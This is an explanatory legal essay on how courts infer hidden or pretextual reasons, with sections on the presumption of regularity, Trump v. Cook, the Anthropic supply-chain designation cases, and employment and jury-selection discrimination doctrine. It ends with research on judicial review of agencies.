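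| Date of the count | Noncompliance | Distrust | Arbitrary and capricious |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 15, 2025 | 16 | over 35 | 52 |
| October 15, 2025 | 20 | over 40 | 58 |
| November 20, 2025 | 26 | over 60 | 68 |

The number of distrust cases had reached 90 by March 2026, according to Just Security's essay on the presumption of regularity. The project has continued, and in October Goodman, Watt and Morganstein-Foley (2026) published *The “Presumption of Regularity” in Trump Administration Litigation (5th edition)*, which documents types of executive conduct that have led courts to depart from the presumption.

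Not all 90 are findings of pretext. In the November 2025 edition, 22 of the roughly 60 distrust entries came under the heading of pretext and retaliatory motives, including orders against law firms and a funding freeze at Harvard. Most of the others concerned what the government told the court, such as false sworn statements, misleading statistics or inconsistent testimony. A lawyer who misstates how many people an agency dismissed damages the government's credibility, but has not necessarily given a false reason for the dismissals. Some of the listed rulings were also preliminary, and some disputes appear in more than one group.

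The larger problem is that the study counts cases in which judges were critical but omits the number of other cases. Without that number, nobody can use the study to estimate how often the government's reasons are false or how much of the increase reflects more lawsuits. An equivalent count for earlier administrations would help too. Partisanship among judges doesn't seem to fully explain the results, since judges appointed by Republican presidents wrote at least 19 of the 68 arbitrary-and-capricious rulings.

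Journalists have found a similar pattern among prosecutors. *Federal Judges Chastise Trump’s Justice Department for “Unlawful,” “Unethical” and “Unseemly” Conduct* (McSwane, Rebala and Astudillo, 2026) reviews hundreds of cases in which judges criticized prosecutors. In one, a Trump-appointed judge said government lawyers had withheld information and misrepresented facts while investigating a hospital's care of transgender children.

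It is harder to say whether a false statement in one case should affect the next. If officials at the same agency gave false reasons last month for a similar decision, a judge has good grounds to be more suspicious of them. A false statement by an immigration officer is much weaker evidence of why a different department changed a rule on water quality. A judge who withdraws the presumption from the entire executive branch may therefore be unfair to honest officials in other agencies. But the same Justice Department often defends all these agencies, and judges have less reason to trust its lawyers' assurances if they have repeatedly turned out to be false.

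According to a Just Security essay, some people regret the loss of the Justice Department's reputation for candor, while others never thought the government deserved an advantage that no other litigant has. The change is clearest in the lower courts, according to the essay. The Supreme Court has consistently granted the administration temporary relief in emergency appeals, even where challengers said officials were acting irregularly.

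### Trump v. Cook

The Supreme Court came closer to addressing the issue in mid-2026, in *Trump v. Cook*. Lisa Cook is a governor of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. Congress allows the president to remove a governor only "for cause", which protects interest-rate decisions from political pressure. In August 2025 Trump announced he was removing Cook, citing allegations that she had made false statements on mortgage applications before she joined the Fed. She denied wrongdoing and sued.

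Solicitor General John Sauer argued that courts should give the president the usual presumption of regularity and not examine his motives. Just Security's *U.S. Supreme Court’s Rejection of the “Presumption of Regularity”* quotes Justice Brett Kavanaugh as worrying that this would encourage officials to "search and destroy". A president who disliked a governor's policies could have people search her past for anything that would pass as cause, and no court could object.

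Chief Justice John Roberts wrote the majority opinion, which Kavanaugh joined. In the passages that Just Security quotes, Roberts said that cause depends at least partly on how serious the alleged misconduct is and whether it relates to the governor's professional duties. The key issue was whether the stated cause really implied she was unfit for the job, or was just "an effort to secure a 'more congenial' replacement". Otherwise, he wrote, any past misstep could serve as a "ready pretext". He also repeated the line from the census case that judges don't have to be more naive than ordinary citizens.

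This can be read in two ways. On the broader reading, which Just Security prefers, courts may examine the president's actual motive, and Roberts extended the reasoning of the census case from agencies to the president. On the narrower reading, the Court only set a high standard for cause and told judges to check carefully whether the facts meet it. Concern about pretext explains the high standard, but a judge applying it need not decide what the president was thinking.

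The readings lead to different results when a real and serious offense is only an excuse. Suppose a president wants lower interest rates, orders a search of a governor's past and discovers that she took bribes. On the narrower reading, he may remove her, since bribery plainly makes her unfit. On the broader one, a court might stop him because he would have ignored the bribes if she had voted his way. Roberts's contrast between real unfitness and a "more congenial" replacement somewhat supports the broader reading. But a judge can assess his two criteria, seriousness and a connection to the job, without knowing anyone's motives. The narrower reading also avoids the awkward result that a corrupt governor could keep her post because the president disliked her for other reasons.

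Thomas again disagreed. Citing the *Chemical Foundation* case, he wrote that the Court had to presume that the president's reasons were valid and had a basis in fact. Adrian Vermeule, a conservative law professor, criticized the majority for its "rather casual endorsement of pretext review" against the president. He suggested that Roberts tended to agree with the many legal academics who think this particular president deserves no presumption. But the test Roberts stated would apply equally to any president who removed a governor. Vermeule's objection would be serious if the Court had made a special rule for Trump, and it is stronger against lower courts that withdraw the presumption because of the administration's record.

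At least one federal court has come close to finding that the administration forfeited the presumption of regularity. Just Security cites a July 2026 ruling from Ohio in which the court said the administration's actions had raised the question of whether it had done so.

### The supply-chain risk designation

A court used nearly all of these tools in a dispute between the US military and the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic makes Claude, a family of AI models that defense and intelligence agencies have used since 2024. Its terms for the military prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets by itself. In fall 2025 the Department of War, as the Department of Defense now calls itself, asked the company to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

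On February 24, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it did not, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", which would exclude it from defense work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused on February 26.

The government then took three actions, which Anthropic challenged in court:

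- On the afternoon of February 27, Trump posted an order on social media telling every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology.
- A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing his department to designate the company a supply-chain risk. He added that no military contractor could do any business with it.
- On March 3 Hegseth signed the formal designation. The statute he used concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system.

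Judge Rita Lin of the federal trial court in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims in August. Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (Northern District of California, 2026) held that the designation was arbitrary and capricious, that the stated reasons appeared pretextual, and that the government had punished the company for its speech.

The government's entire written rationale was a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who was also negotiating the contract with Anthropic. He wrote it on March 2, the first business day after the two social media posts and the day before the formal designation. Because the memo came after the posts, it could not have been the basis for them, and Lin inferred that officials had produced it to justify a result Hegseth had already ordered. The file also contained an earlier report from an outside vendor, dated February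 26, but she found no evidence in it of the risks the government described.

She then compared the memo with what officials had done. Michael wrote that Anthropic was a "hostile party" that might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. But only days before, Hegseth had considered declaring the company's services essential to national security. On March 4, the day after the designation, Michael wrote to Amodei in an email about the contract, "I think we are very close here." In April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos, and news reports said the National Security Agency had begun using it. Lin thought people who really feared sabotage would not behave like this.

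The central fear also turned out to have no technical basis. Anthropic submitted evidence that it cannot access, change or shut down a model once the military has installed it, and the government did not dispute this. Michael repeated the fear in a sworn statement on March 17 but dropped it a week later. The government's lawyers then argued that Anthropic might secretly tamper with some future version of Claude.

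Michael's March 4 email was not part of the administrative record. Lin admitted it under the bad-faith exception, reasoning that the record already contained significant evidence of pretext. This avoids the circularity in the exception, because the evidence that justified looking outside the agency's file came from the file itself. Lin added that she would have reached the same conclusion without the email.

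Judge Lin could also look beyond the record because Anthropic had brought constitutional claims, which she explained courts in her region do not confine to the agency's file. She could therefore consider a sworn account of the February 24 meeting, at which Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" and did not mention any danger from its models. Once Anthropic had shown that its speech was a substantial reason for the government's actions, the government had to prove that it would have acted the same way anyway, not just that it could have.

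### The government's side

The government's main argument was that this was a disagreement about a contract. The military needs to know that its tools will work, and a supplier that insists on restrictions gives it a reason to choose another. Lin agreed that the department could do so, but she rejected the much wider punishment. The government conceded that no statute authorized Hegseth's order that defense contractors stop doing business with Anthropic.

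The government also said it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused quietly. Lin pointed out that the military had accepted the two restrictions for two years, while giving the company a top-secret clearance and praising its work. Nobody had recorded a supply-chain concern until the dispute became public. Michael wrote in his memo that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

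The government argued that officials would have stopped negotiating when Amodei spoke out if the designation had been about speech. Lin replied that they were negotiating in private while punishing the company in public. Her explanation is possible, but the continued talks also fit a simpler one. Hegseth had threatened the designation to make Anthropic accept a contract term, and he may have carried out the threat for the same purpose. In that case the fear of sabotage would still be a pretext, but the real reason would be bargaining pressure, not a wish to silence a critic. As in the census case, the evidence against the stated reason is stronger than the evidence for any particular hidden one.

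The government defended the speed of the decision by citing *Biden v. Texas* (2022), in which the Supreme Court accepted that an official may have a preferred outcome before the formal process begins. Lin distinguished that case because the agency there had taken six weeks to reconsider a question it had already studied, whereas Hegseth's department took two business days.

The government's strongest argument was for deference. Judges know little about military technology, and Congress asked the department to make predictions about security. An AI model is also hard to inspect, so a supplier could conceivably hide a change in a new version. Judge Lin accepted that she owed deference but noted that many suppliers could hide a change and that the military tests every version before using it. She thought Anthropic differed from them only in having asked questions and argued in public.

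Lin held that Anthropic was entitled to have the designation canceled, not just sent back for a better explanation. The government had already appealed her preliminary order from March. The Ninth Circuit paused that appeal at both sides' request until the D.C. Circuit had decided a related case.

### A different result in Washington

There were two cases because the department had used two statutes, according to the legal news site Lawfare's coverage of a hearing before Lin. Under the second statute, Anthropic had to sue in the D.C. Circuit. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reported that the court refused in April to suspend the second designation while it considered the case. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* reported that the judges weighed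 a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial interference in how the military obtains vital technology during a conflict.

In September the same three D.C. Circuit judges upheld the designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, found "ample support" for the department's view that Claude presented a risk. He wrote that Anthropic admits it builds restrictions into its models, and that these had stopped Claude from doing tasks that government users requested. A recent dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation had also left the department unsure that Claude would work when needed.

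Lin had treated similar facts as minor. In the incident she described, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, not the one built for national security work, and Anthropic had helped fix the problem. She also noted that Amodei had told the department, before any of the three actions, that the company did not object to Claude's use in the overseas operation.

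Part of the difference comes from the wording of the statutes. The statute before Lin requires a risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system, while the one before Katsas covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product to disrupt its use. A court can more easily apply the second definition to a supplier that openly limits what its product will do.

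But the two courts also disagreed about motive, which the wording of the statutes cannot explain. Lin found that the government acted because Anthropic had criticized it in public. The D.C. Circuit held that the department excluded the company for refusing a contract term the department considered essential, not for supporting stricter regulation of AI. Anthropic refused the term and publicly defended its refusal at almost the same time, so the timing doesn't show which explanation is right. It would help to know how the department would have treated a company that refused the term quietly, or one that criticized the department publicly but then accepted the term.

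On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, according to the case summary *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (Krumins and Ligon, 2026). The company argues that the ruling would expose American businesses to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. As of November 20, the full court had not decided whether to take the case. Morse (2026) predicted that day in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it probably would, because it has reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Those cases show that the court is willing to reverse such rulings, but not how often it declines to rehear them.

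## How do courts infer a hidden reason from comparisons and changing stories?

A court reviewing an agency often has no similar decision for comparison, because decisions such as adding a question to the census or excluding an AI company from defense work happen only once. But an employer disciplines dozens of workers under the same rules, and a prosecutor choosing a jury accepts some people and rejects others on the same day. American courts test stated reasons much more often in employment and jury cases, and they rely heavily on comparators, which are similar cases that the decision-maker treated differently. Comparators help courts test whether the stated reason explains the decision.

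### The mechanic who blocked the road

In 1964 the aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas laid off Percy Green, a Black mechanic and civil rights activist in St. Louis. Green believed the layoff and the company's hiring practices were racist, so he and other protesters stopped their cars on the main roads to the plant as the morning shift arrived. Police towed his car, and he pleaded guilty to obstructing traffic. The next year the company advertised for mechanics and Green applied. It rejected him, citing this "stall-in" and a later protest in which someone chained an office door shut.

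In *McDonnell Douglas Corp. v. Green* (1973), Green sued under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bans job discrimination based on race, sex, religion and national origin. Justice Lewis Powell, writing for the U.S. Supreme Court, set out three steps for such cases.

1. The applicant makes a prima facie case, meaning enough evidence to require an answer. Green had to show that he belonged to a racial minority, that he applied and was qualified for an open job, that the company rejected him, and that it kept looking for people with his qualifications.
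2. The employer gives a legitimate, nondiscriminatory reason.
3. The applicant gets a fair chance to prove that this reason is a pretext.

The first step rules out two common innocent explanations, that the applicant was unqualified or that there was no job. The company met the second step by citing the stall-in. For the third, Powell thought the most useful evidence would be that the company had kept white employees who did something of "comparable seriousness" against it. Nobody disputed that Green had blocked the road, but if the company forgave white workers for similar conduct, the stall-in would not explain why it rejected him.

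### What a false reason proves

Melvin Hicks, a Black shift commander at a Missouri halfway house, had a satisfactory record until new managers took over in January 1984. By June they had suspended, reprimanded, demoted and fired him. The trial judge did not believe their reasons, because they had punished no other supervisor for subordinates' violations, they had overlooked worse lapses by his colleagues, and his boss had provoked the argument that led to his dismissal. Hicks still lost, because the judge found that he had proved "a crusade to terminate him" but not that race, rather than personal dislike, motivated it.

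An appeals court ruled that Hicks should win automatically because he had disproved every reason his employer gave. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed, five to four, in *St. Mary's Honor Center v. Hicks* (1993). Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that Title VII punishes discrimination, not unconvincing explanations. A judge or jury who disbelieves the employer may infer discrimination but does not have to.

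Justice David Souter, dissenting, thought this rewarded dishonest employers, because a worker would now have to disprove every reason a judge might find in the evidence, including reasons the employer had never given. Scalia replied that a company has to rely on its employees' accounts of what they were thinking, and that a witness whom a judge narrowly disbelieves is not necessarily a liar.

After *Hicks*, some appeals courts required workers to produce further evidence of discrimination even after they had shown that the employer's reason was false. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected this requirement in *Reeves v. Sanderson Plumbing Products, Inc.* (2000), an age discrimination case. Roger Reeves, 57, had worked for the company for 40 years when it fired him, supposedly for keeping inaccurate attendance records. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor gave two reasons why a jury could infer discrimination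 from a false explanation. First, a party's dishonesty about an important fact can be evidence of guilt. Second, the employer knows best why it acted, so if its explanation fails, discrimination may be the most likely one left.

The second argument depends on what other explanations remain. If a manager invented a complaint about Reeves to make room for a nephew, the lie would be weak evidence of age discrimination. O'Connor accepted that an employer should win if the evidence clearly revealed another, nondiscriminatory motive. Reeves countered such alternatives by testifying that the director who pushed for his dismissal had told him he was so old he must have come over on the Mayflower.

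The company's account also changed. According to Reeves, the director told him on the day of his dismissal that he had failed to record one employee's absence on two days. Reeves had been in the hospital both days. At trial, the company's president said Reeves had intentionally falsified pay records, but the company offered evidence only that the records were inaccurate. A changing story is suspicious because someone who invented a reason may have to replace it when the facts contradict it, while someone who remembers the real reason can repeat it. A change is weaker evidence of a hidden reason if the later account only adds detail.

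An honest mistake, like the permit officer's misreading of the flood survey, is not a pretext. Federal appeals courts generally ask whether the employer honestly believed its reason, not whether the reason was correct. That defense was hard to make in Reeves's case. Most of the supposed errors were 7 a.m. arrival times, and the director admitted knowing that the time clock sometimes failed and that supervisors then wrote in 7 a.m. by hand.

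### Striking jurors

In American trials, each side may use peremptory strikes to reject some prospective jurors without giving a reason. For decades, prosecutors could use these strikes to remove every Black person from a jury. Under a 1965 ruling, a defendant had to prove that the state did this in case after case, which was almost impossible.

*Batson v. Kentucky* (1986) allowed a defendant to rely on evidence from a single trial. The test resembles the one for employment discrimination. The defendant points to signs that the prosecutor struck jurors because of race, the prosecutor gives race-neutral reasons, and the judge decides whether those were the actual reasons. The second step is very easy to pass. In *Purkett v. Elem* (1995), where the prosecutor had objected to a juror's long hair and beard, the Supreme Court held that a reason need not be plausible at that stage. The outcome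 therefore depends almost entirely on the third step, where defendants have used three main kinds of evidence.

Mississippi tried Curtis Flowers, a Black man, six times for four murders in Winona, a town of about 5,000 people. Over those trials, the same prosecutor struck 41 of the 42 Black prospective jurors he could have struck. In the sixth trial, he said he struck Carolyn Wright, a Black prospective juror, partly because she knew several defense witnesses and had worked at the same Wal-Mart as Flowers's father. Wright had connections to 34 people involved in the case, but the prosecutor accepted three white prospective jurors who had connections to 31, 27 and 18 people involved. Two of those three had served members of Flowers's family at a bank.

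The comparison was imperfect because the furniture store had once sued Wright over a debt. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Flowers v. Mississippi* (2019), Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that a comparator need not be identical. He added that the state had never explained why a debt Wright had paid off long before would affect her judgment in a murder trial.

**Unequal questioning.** In *Flowers v. Mississippi*, the prosecution asked the five Black prospective jurors it struck 145 questions, or 29 each. It asked the 11 white jurors who served 12 questions in total. The prosecution said it did so because the jurors' circumstances differed. Justice Kavanaugh rejected this explanation after comparing two prospective jurors. The prosecution asked Dianne Copper, who was Black, 18 follow-up questions about her relationships with Flowers's family and witnesses. It asked no such questions of Pamela Chesteen,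 who was white and knew several members of the family.

Unequal questioning also makes comparable jurors harder to find. A prosecutor who closely questions only Black jurors will collect possible objections to them, while the transcript will contain little about white jurors for comparison. The U.S. Supreme Court therefore treated the difference in questioning as itself evidence of discrimination, though not enough to prove it alone. Kavanaugh also considered several false statements, such as the prosecutor's claim that one Black juror was Flowers's aunt. He accepted that lawyers make honest mistakes in a hurried hearing, but thought a series of mistakes about Black jurors was revealing.

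**Private notes.** An all-white jury in Georgia sentenced Timothy Foster, a Black man, to death after prosecutors struck every Black prospective juror. His lawyers obtained the prosecution's notes 19 years later, according to *Foster v. Chatman*, the Death Penalty Information Center's summary of the 2016 ruling. Someone had highlighted each Black prospective juror's name in green. The first five of the six names on a list of "definite NO's" were those of Black jurors (Federalist Society). An investigator had written in a draft statement that if prosecutors had to pick one of the Black jurors, a particular person "might be okay" (U.S. Supreme Court).

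The state replied that it had tracked race only to be able to answer accusations of discrimination. This was possible, since the Supreme Court had decided *Batson* only months before the trial. But the state had not mentioned this explanation in 30 years, and the U.S. Supreme Court (2016) said it "reeks of afterthought." Foster won seven to one. He got the notes only because of Georgia's open-records law.

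### May a judge think of a better reason?

Dallas County prosecutors struck 10 of the 11 qualified Black people from the jury panel at Thomas Miller-El's murder trial. A federal appeals court defended the strike of one of them, Joe Warren, by saying he seemed generally ambivalent about the death penalty. The prosecutors had given a narrower reason, which applied equally well to white people they had accepted.

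In *Miller-El v. Dretke* (2005), the U.S. Supreme Court majority refused to consider a substitute reason for striking a juror. Souter wrote that prosecutors must state their reasons as best they can and that a court must judge the strike by those reasons. A stated reason that turns out to be false remains evidence of pretext even if a judge can imagine a better one. This resembles the *Chenery* rule for agencies, but it is justified by the need to determine what motivated the prosecutors rather than by delegated power. A reason that a judge thought of years later could not show their motive.

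Souter had made a similar argument in *Hicks* and lost. The two rulings are hard to reconcile fully, because the person alleging discrimination has to prove it in both kinds of case. One difference is that a prosecutor explains a strike personally and almost immediately, and so has less excuse for omitting the real reason, whereas a company may have to gather its reasons from several employees long after the event. Still, the halfway house won at trial because its motive might have been personal dislike, which was not among its stated reasons.

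### When a reason is only part of the story

Courts have to deal with decisions that had several causes. In *Mt. Healthy City School District v. Doyle* (1977), an Ohio school board declined to rehire a teacher because he had told a radio station about a memo on teachers' dress and had made obscene gestures at students. The Constitution protected only what he told the station. The Supreme Court held that once the teacher showed that his protected speech was a substantial reason for the decision, the board could still win by proving that it would have made the same decision without it. Otherwise, a weak teacher could make himself hard to dismiss by saying something controversial.

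In a hypothetical example of this test, Lena Ortiz applies to be a dispatcher at a trucking company. The manager says he rejected her because she has never used the company's routing software. If Ortiz has used it for four years, as her application said, the reason is false. If she has never used it, the reason is true but may still have had no effect on the decision.

Suppose the manager scores each interview out of 100, subtracts points if the candidate lacks software experience, and secretly subtracts further points if the candidate is a woman. He hires anyone whose final score is at least 70. Ortiz scores 85 in her interview.

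| Points off for software | Points off for being a woman | Final score | Score if she were a man | Score if she knew the software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 65, rejected | 85, hired | 65, rejected |
| 10 | 10 | 65, rejected | 75, hired | 75, hired |
| 20 | 10 | 55, rejected | 65, rejected | 75, hired |
| 20 | 20 | 45, rejected | 65, rejected | 65, rejected |

In the first row, the stated reason is true but idle, meaning it did not affect the decision. In the other three, it is partial, because the manager did count the missing experience against her. The missing experience would be enough on its own to reject her in the last two rows, but not in the second.

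The best comparator is a man who also scored 85 and had never used the software. The company hires him in the first two rows, which exposes the discrimination. In the last two it rejects him too, so the comparison doesn't reveal that the manager penalized Ortiz for being a woman. Comparators show whether a factor changed the result, so they can miss one that influenced the decision without changing the result. Experiments that change one detail in a question to an AI model have the same limitation.

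The company could also use a misleading comparison. In the second row, it would hire a woman who had the same interview score and knew the software, and it could cite her as proof that it treats women fairly.

Since 1991 a worker has been able to win under Title VII by showing that sex or race was a motivating factor, even if the employer also had other reasons. If the employer proves that it would have made the same decision anyway, as it could in the last two rows, the worker gets neither damages nor the job. In jury selection cases, the Supreme Court asks whether race motivated a prosecutor's strike of a juror "in substantial part." It has not decided whether the prosecutor can then defend the strike by proving that the juror would have been struck anyway.

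This creates a problem for the third *McDonnell Douglas* step. In the second row, the manager's reason is true and made a difference, so Ortiz may struggle to prove that it was a pretext, even though she would have got the job if she were a man. Justice Clarence Thomas, joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch, wrote in 2025 that requiring proof of pretext "demands more than the text of Title VII," as Bloomberg Government's *Two Justices Back Critics of Pretext in Job Discrimination Test* reports. This objection would help workers, whereas his similar one in the census case would have helped the government.

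Thomas was writing separately in *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services*, where the Court rejected rules that made discrimination harder to prove for members of majority groups, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services*. The Court left the three steps in place. In January 2026 it declined without comment to hear a case challenging them, according to Employment Law Worldview's *Rethinking Summary Judgment in Employment Discrimination Litigation* (2026). It turned away another in May, according to Mealey's *High Court Rejects Cases On Union Authority, McDonnell Douglas, DEI Bias, More* (2026). JD Supra's *The erosion of McDonnell Douglas* describes how lower courts still disagree about how thoroughly a worker must disprove the employer's reason before a jury can hear the case.

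### Why *Batson* is easy to defeat

*Batson* challenges rarely succeed on appeal. The Berkeley Law Death Penalty Clinic's *Whitewashing the Jury Box* (2020) reports that courts found a violation in 18 of 683 California appeals (2.6%) decided from 2006 to 2018. Pollitt and Warren's *Thirty Years of Disappointment* (2016) examined 114 North Carolina appellate rulings and found none in favor of a minority juror when the prosecutor had given a reason for the strike.

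These figures do not measure how often trial judges block a strike, since a defendant who wins an objection to a strike has no reason to appeal it. It is also unknown how many of the strikes were actually motivated by race. But appeals courts defer heavily to trial judges on whether a prosecutor is sincere, so we would expect few successful appeals even if many violations occurred.

In *Batson* itself, Justice Thurgood Marshall warned that any prosecutor could easily give a neutral reason and that judges were poorly equipped to question it. Complaints about a juror's manner are especially hard to check, because a transcript does not record whether someone looked nervous. Marshall also worried about unconscious racism. A prosecutor might sincerely find a Black juror sullen without noticing that he would have described a white juror who acted the same way differently. Comparing the Black juror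 with a similar white juror he accepted might reveal this bias, while questioning him about his honesty would not.

A comparison is useful only if somebody makes it and a judge considers it. At Terry Pitchford's murder trial in Mississippi, the prosecutor struck four of five Black prospective jurors. He said that one had returned late to court, that two had brothers with convictions for violence, and that the fourth was a young, unmarried father like Pitchford. The judge declared each reason race-neutral but didn't decide whether any was a pretext. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Pitchford v. Cain* (2026), five justices held that the judge had skipped this third step of the inquiry and that Pitchford had not given up his right to it. Kavanaugh wrote that comparing struck jurors with similar white ones is often the only way to prove a violation. Gorsuch, dissenting with three others, pointed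 out that Pitchford's lawyers had made no such comparison during jury selection, and that one of them later admitted failing to challenge the reasons as pretexts.

The prosecutor was Doug Evans, who also tried Flowers, according to the Equal Justice Initiative's *Supreme Court Rules for Man on Mississippi Death Row*. The Supreme Court ruled more than 20 years after the crime and sent the case back for further proceedings without deciding whether Evans's reasons were genuine.

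Justice Stephen Breyer argued in *Miller-El* that courts should abolish peremptory strikes. He wrote that the use of stereotypes in choosing juries seemed "better organized and more systematized than ever before," as The New York Times reported. Washington State chose a less drastic remedy in 2018. Its judges ask whether an objective observer could view race as a factor in the strike, and they presume certain common explanations invalid, such as a juror's distrust of the police. A defendant there no longer has to prove what the prosecutor was thinking. The drawback is that a judge may block a strike that the prosecutor made for a genuine reason.

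## Does review produce more honest reasons or only better-written ones?

Officials who expect a judge to read their reasons might decide more carefully and explain themselves honestly, or they might only learn which explanations courts accept. Researchers rarely measure honesty directly, because they would have to know why officials really acted. They have mostly studied what is easier to count, such as what agencies do after losing and how judges vote.

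### What agencies do after they lose

In *To the Chevron Station*, a large study of how agency decisions fared in the federal appeals courts between the 1960s and the 1980s, Schuck and Elliott (1990) found that challengers eventually obtained a major change in the agency's position in about 40% of the cases that courts sent back. The study questioned whether a court's ruling controls what the agency does next, as lawyers who propose reforms to judicial review usually assume.

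So a remand often matters, but the figure is weak evidence about honesty. An agency that reaches the same result twice may have had a good reason that it explained badly the first time, or it may have improved only the writing. The Securities and Exchange Commission reissued its *Chenery* order with a longer explanation, and a count of outcomes can't show which of these happened. An agency that changes its position may be responding to an election rather than to the court.

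Immigrants seem to do better after a remand. Walker and Saywell (*Remand and Dialogue in Administrative Law*, 2019) used a freedom-of-information request to obtain the decisions that immigration officials made after appeals courts sent cases back. The immigrant won on a remanded issue half the time and was denied relief in about 20% of cases. The remaining outcomes were harder to classify. The process took 2.2 years on average.

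The Board of Immigration Appeals, which hears appeals within the Justice Department, discussed the court's reasoning in nearly 80% of its decisions, and extensively in nearly 25%. Walker and Saywell conclude that the agency usually seems to be listening. That is reasonable, but a board that only wanted to avoid a second reversal would also discuss the court's reasoning. The immigrants in these cases were also unusual, because lawyers represented 92% of them and appeals courts review fewer than 2% of immigration decisions.

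An agency can sometimes fix its explanation without changing anything else. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) should have considered costs when it decided whether to regulate hazardous emissions from power plants. The EPA reissued the rule in early 2016 using cost data already in its files (Glicksman and Hammond 2017, *Agency Behavior and Discretion on Remand*). Most of the power companies that had challenged the rule asked the court to leave it in force while the EPA considered costs, because they had already paid for the equipment. The EPA did answer a question it had previously refused to consider. But it already had a rule to defend, so the new explanation is weak evidence that it would have dropped the rule if the costs had looked worse.

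Glicksman and Hammond suspect that unless a court gives specific orders, an agency has almost as much freedom after a remand as it had before. They offer this as a hypothesis for others to test. The census case is consistent with this, since the government dropped the citizenship question without giving the Court another reason for adding it.

### Whether judges reward good reasons

Review gives agencies an incentive to reason well only if judges respond to the reasoning. *The Real World of Arbitrariness Review* (Miles and Sunstein, 2008) examined how appeals judges voted when challengers called an agency's decision arbitrary. Judges appointed by Republican presidents were more likely to reject liberal decisions than conservative ones, and judges appointed by Democrats did the opposite. *Depoliticizing Administrative Law* (Sunstein and Miles, 2009) reports that the pattern was strongest when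 presidents of the same party had appointed all three judges on a panel.

Miles and Sunstein think their results cast "grave doubts" on the idea that hard-look review is a neutral safeguard against agencies' mistakes and biases, though they do not claim that politics dominates judges' votes. They suggest that courts might apply this review less strictly. Another possibility is that judges of both parties reject hopeless explanations and disagree mainly about close cases. Even then, an agency with a close case has to guess which judges it will get. Its lawyers will want an explanation that would satisfy the most hostile likely panel, which may differ from the one its staff would have written for each other.

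### Does review slow agencies down?

Critics say that hard-look review makes rules take so much work to defend that agencies write fewer of them, a problem they call ossification. One of their main examples is a 1992 ruling against the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which had tried to set exposure limits for 428 air contaminants in a single rule. The Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected the rule because OSHA had not explained the risk from each substance. The judges accepted that the agency did not have the resources to analyze all 428 in detail, but held that the statute required that analysis.

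Scholars disagree about whether this kind of demand helps. In 1991 another appeals court canceled an EPA ban on asbestos products and asked for more analysis, including of substitute products. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein thought the judges had made some errors but had usefully stopped the EPA from relying on unjustified assumptions. Thomas McGarity, a leading critic of ossification, wrote that the judges lacked the necessary expertise and "almost certainly got it wrong".

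Some evidence also contradicts the critics. Studies by William Jordan and Judge Patricia Wald found that courts rarely send back important rules in a way that stops agencies from achieving their main goals (cited in Stephenson, 2006, *A Costly Signaling Theory of Hard Look Review*). Rossi, who surveyed decisions by the federal energy regulator, found some support for a weak version of the ossification claim but rejected the strong version, in which review paralyzes an agency.

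Studies of remanded rules cover only the rules that agencies wrote and then had to defend, an obvious limitation that Jordan acknowledged. They omit rules that officials abandoned because the explanation would have taken five years, and the months officials spent answering trivial objections to rules that survived. An agency may also make policy in some other way that courts find harder to supervise. There is good evidence that losing in court seldom ends an important policy, but it does not show how many policies the prospect of litigation prevents.

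### Stephenson's model

Stephenson suggests that the effort an explanation takes may be useful to judges. Even if the critics are right that judges can't understand a technical explanation and that agency lawyers can write a plausible one for almost any decision, a judge could still learn how much the agency values a rule from how thoroughly it explains it. An agency will not put much work into explaining a rule it hardly values.

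In the model, an agency knows how much good its rule will do, while a court knows only the range of possibilities. They share a goal but disagree about how large the benefit must be to justify the cost. The court cannot check the agency's analysis, but it can roughly estimate how much time and money the agency spent on it.

In one of Stephenson's examples, OSHA is considering a limit on a workplace pollutant. The limit would save between zero and 20 lives a year, with every number in that range equally likely. OSHA thinks the rule is worth having if it saves at least 12 lives, while the court would want at least 18. Writing the explanation takes staff time away from other safety work, so its burden can also be measured in lives.

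If OSHA issues the rule with no explanation, the court can infer that it will save at least 12 lives, the minimum OSHA would accept. The rule could then save anywhere from 12 to 20 lives, and the average of 16 is too low for the court. Now suppose OSHA produces a record that costs it the equivalent of four lives. OSHA would do this only if the rule saved at least four lives more than its minimum. If the rule would save only 15, OSHA would drop it rather than produce the record. The court can therefore infer from the record that the rule will save at least 16 lives.

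| Cost of the record, in lives | OSHA proceeds only if the rule saves at least | Court's estimate of lives saved | Court's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 16 | Cancels the rule |
| 2 | 14 | 17 | Cancels the rule |
| 4 | 16 | 18 | Upholds the rule |

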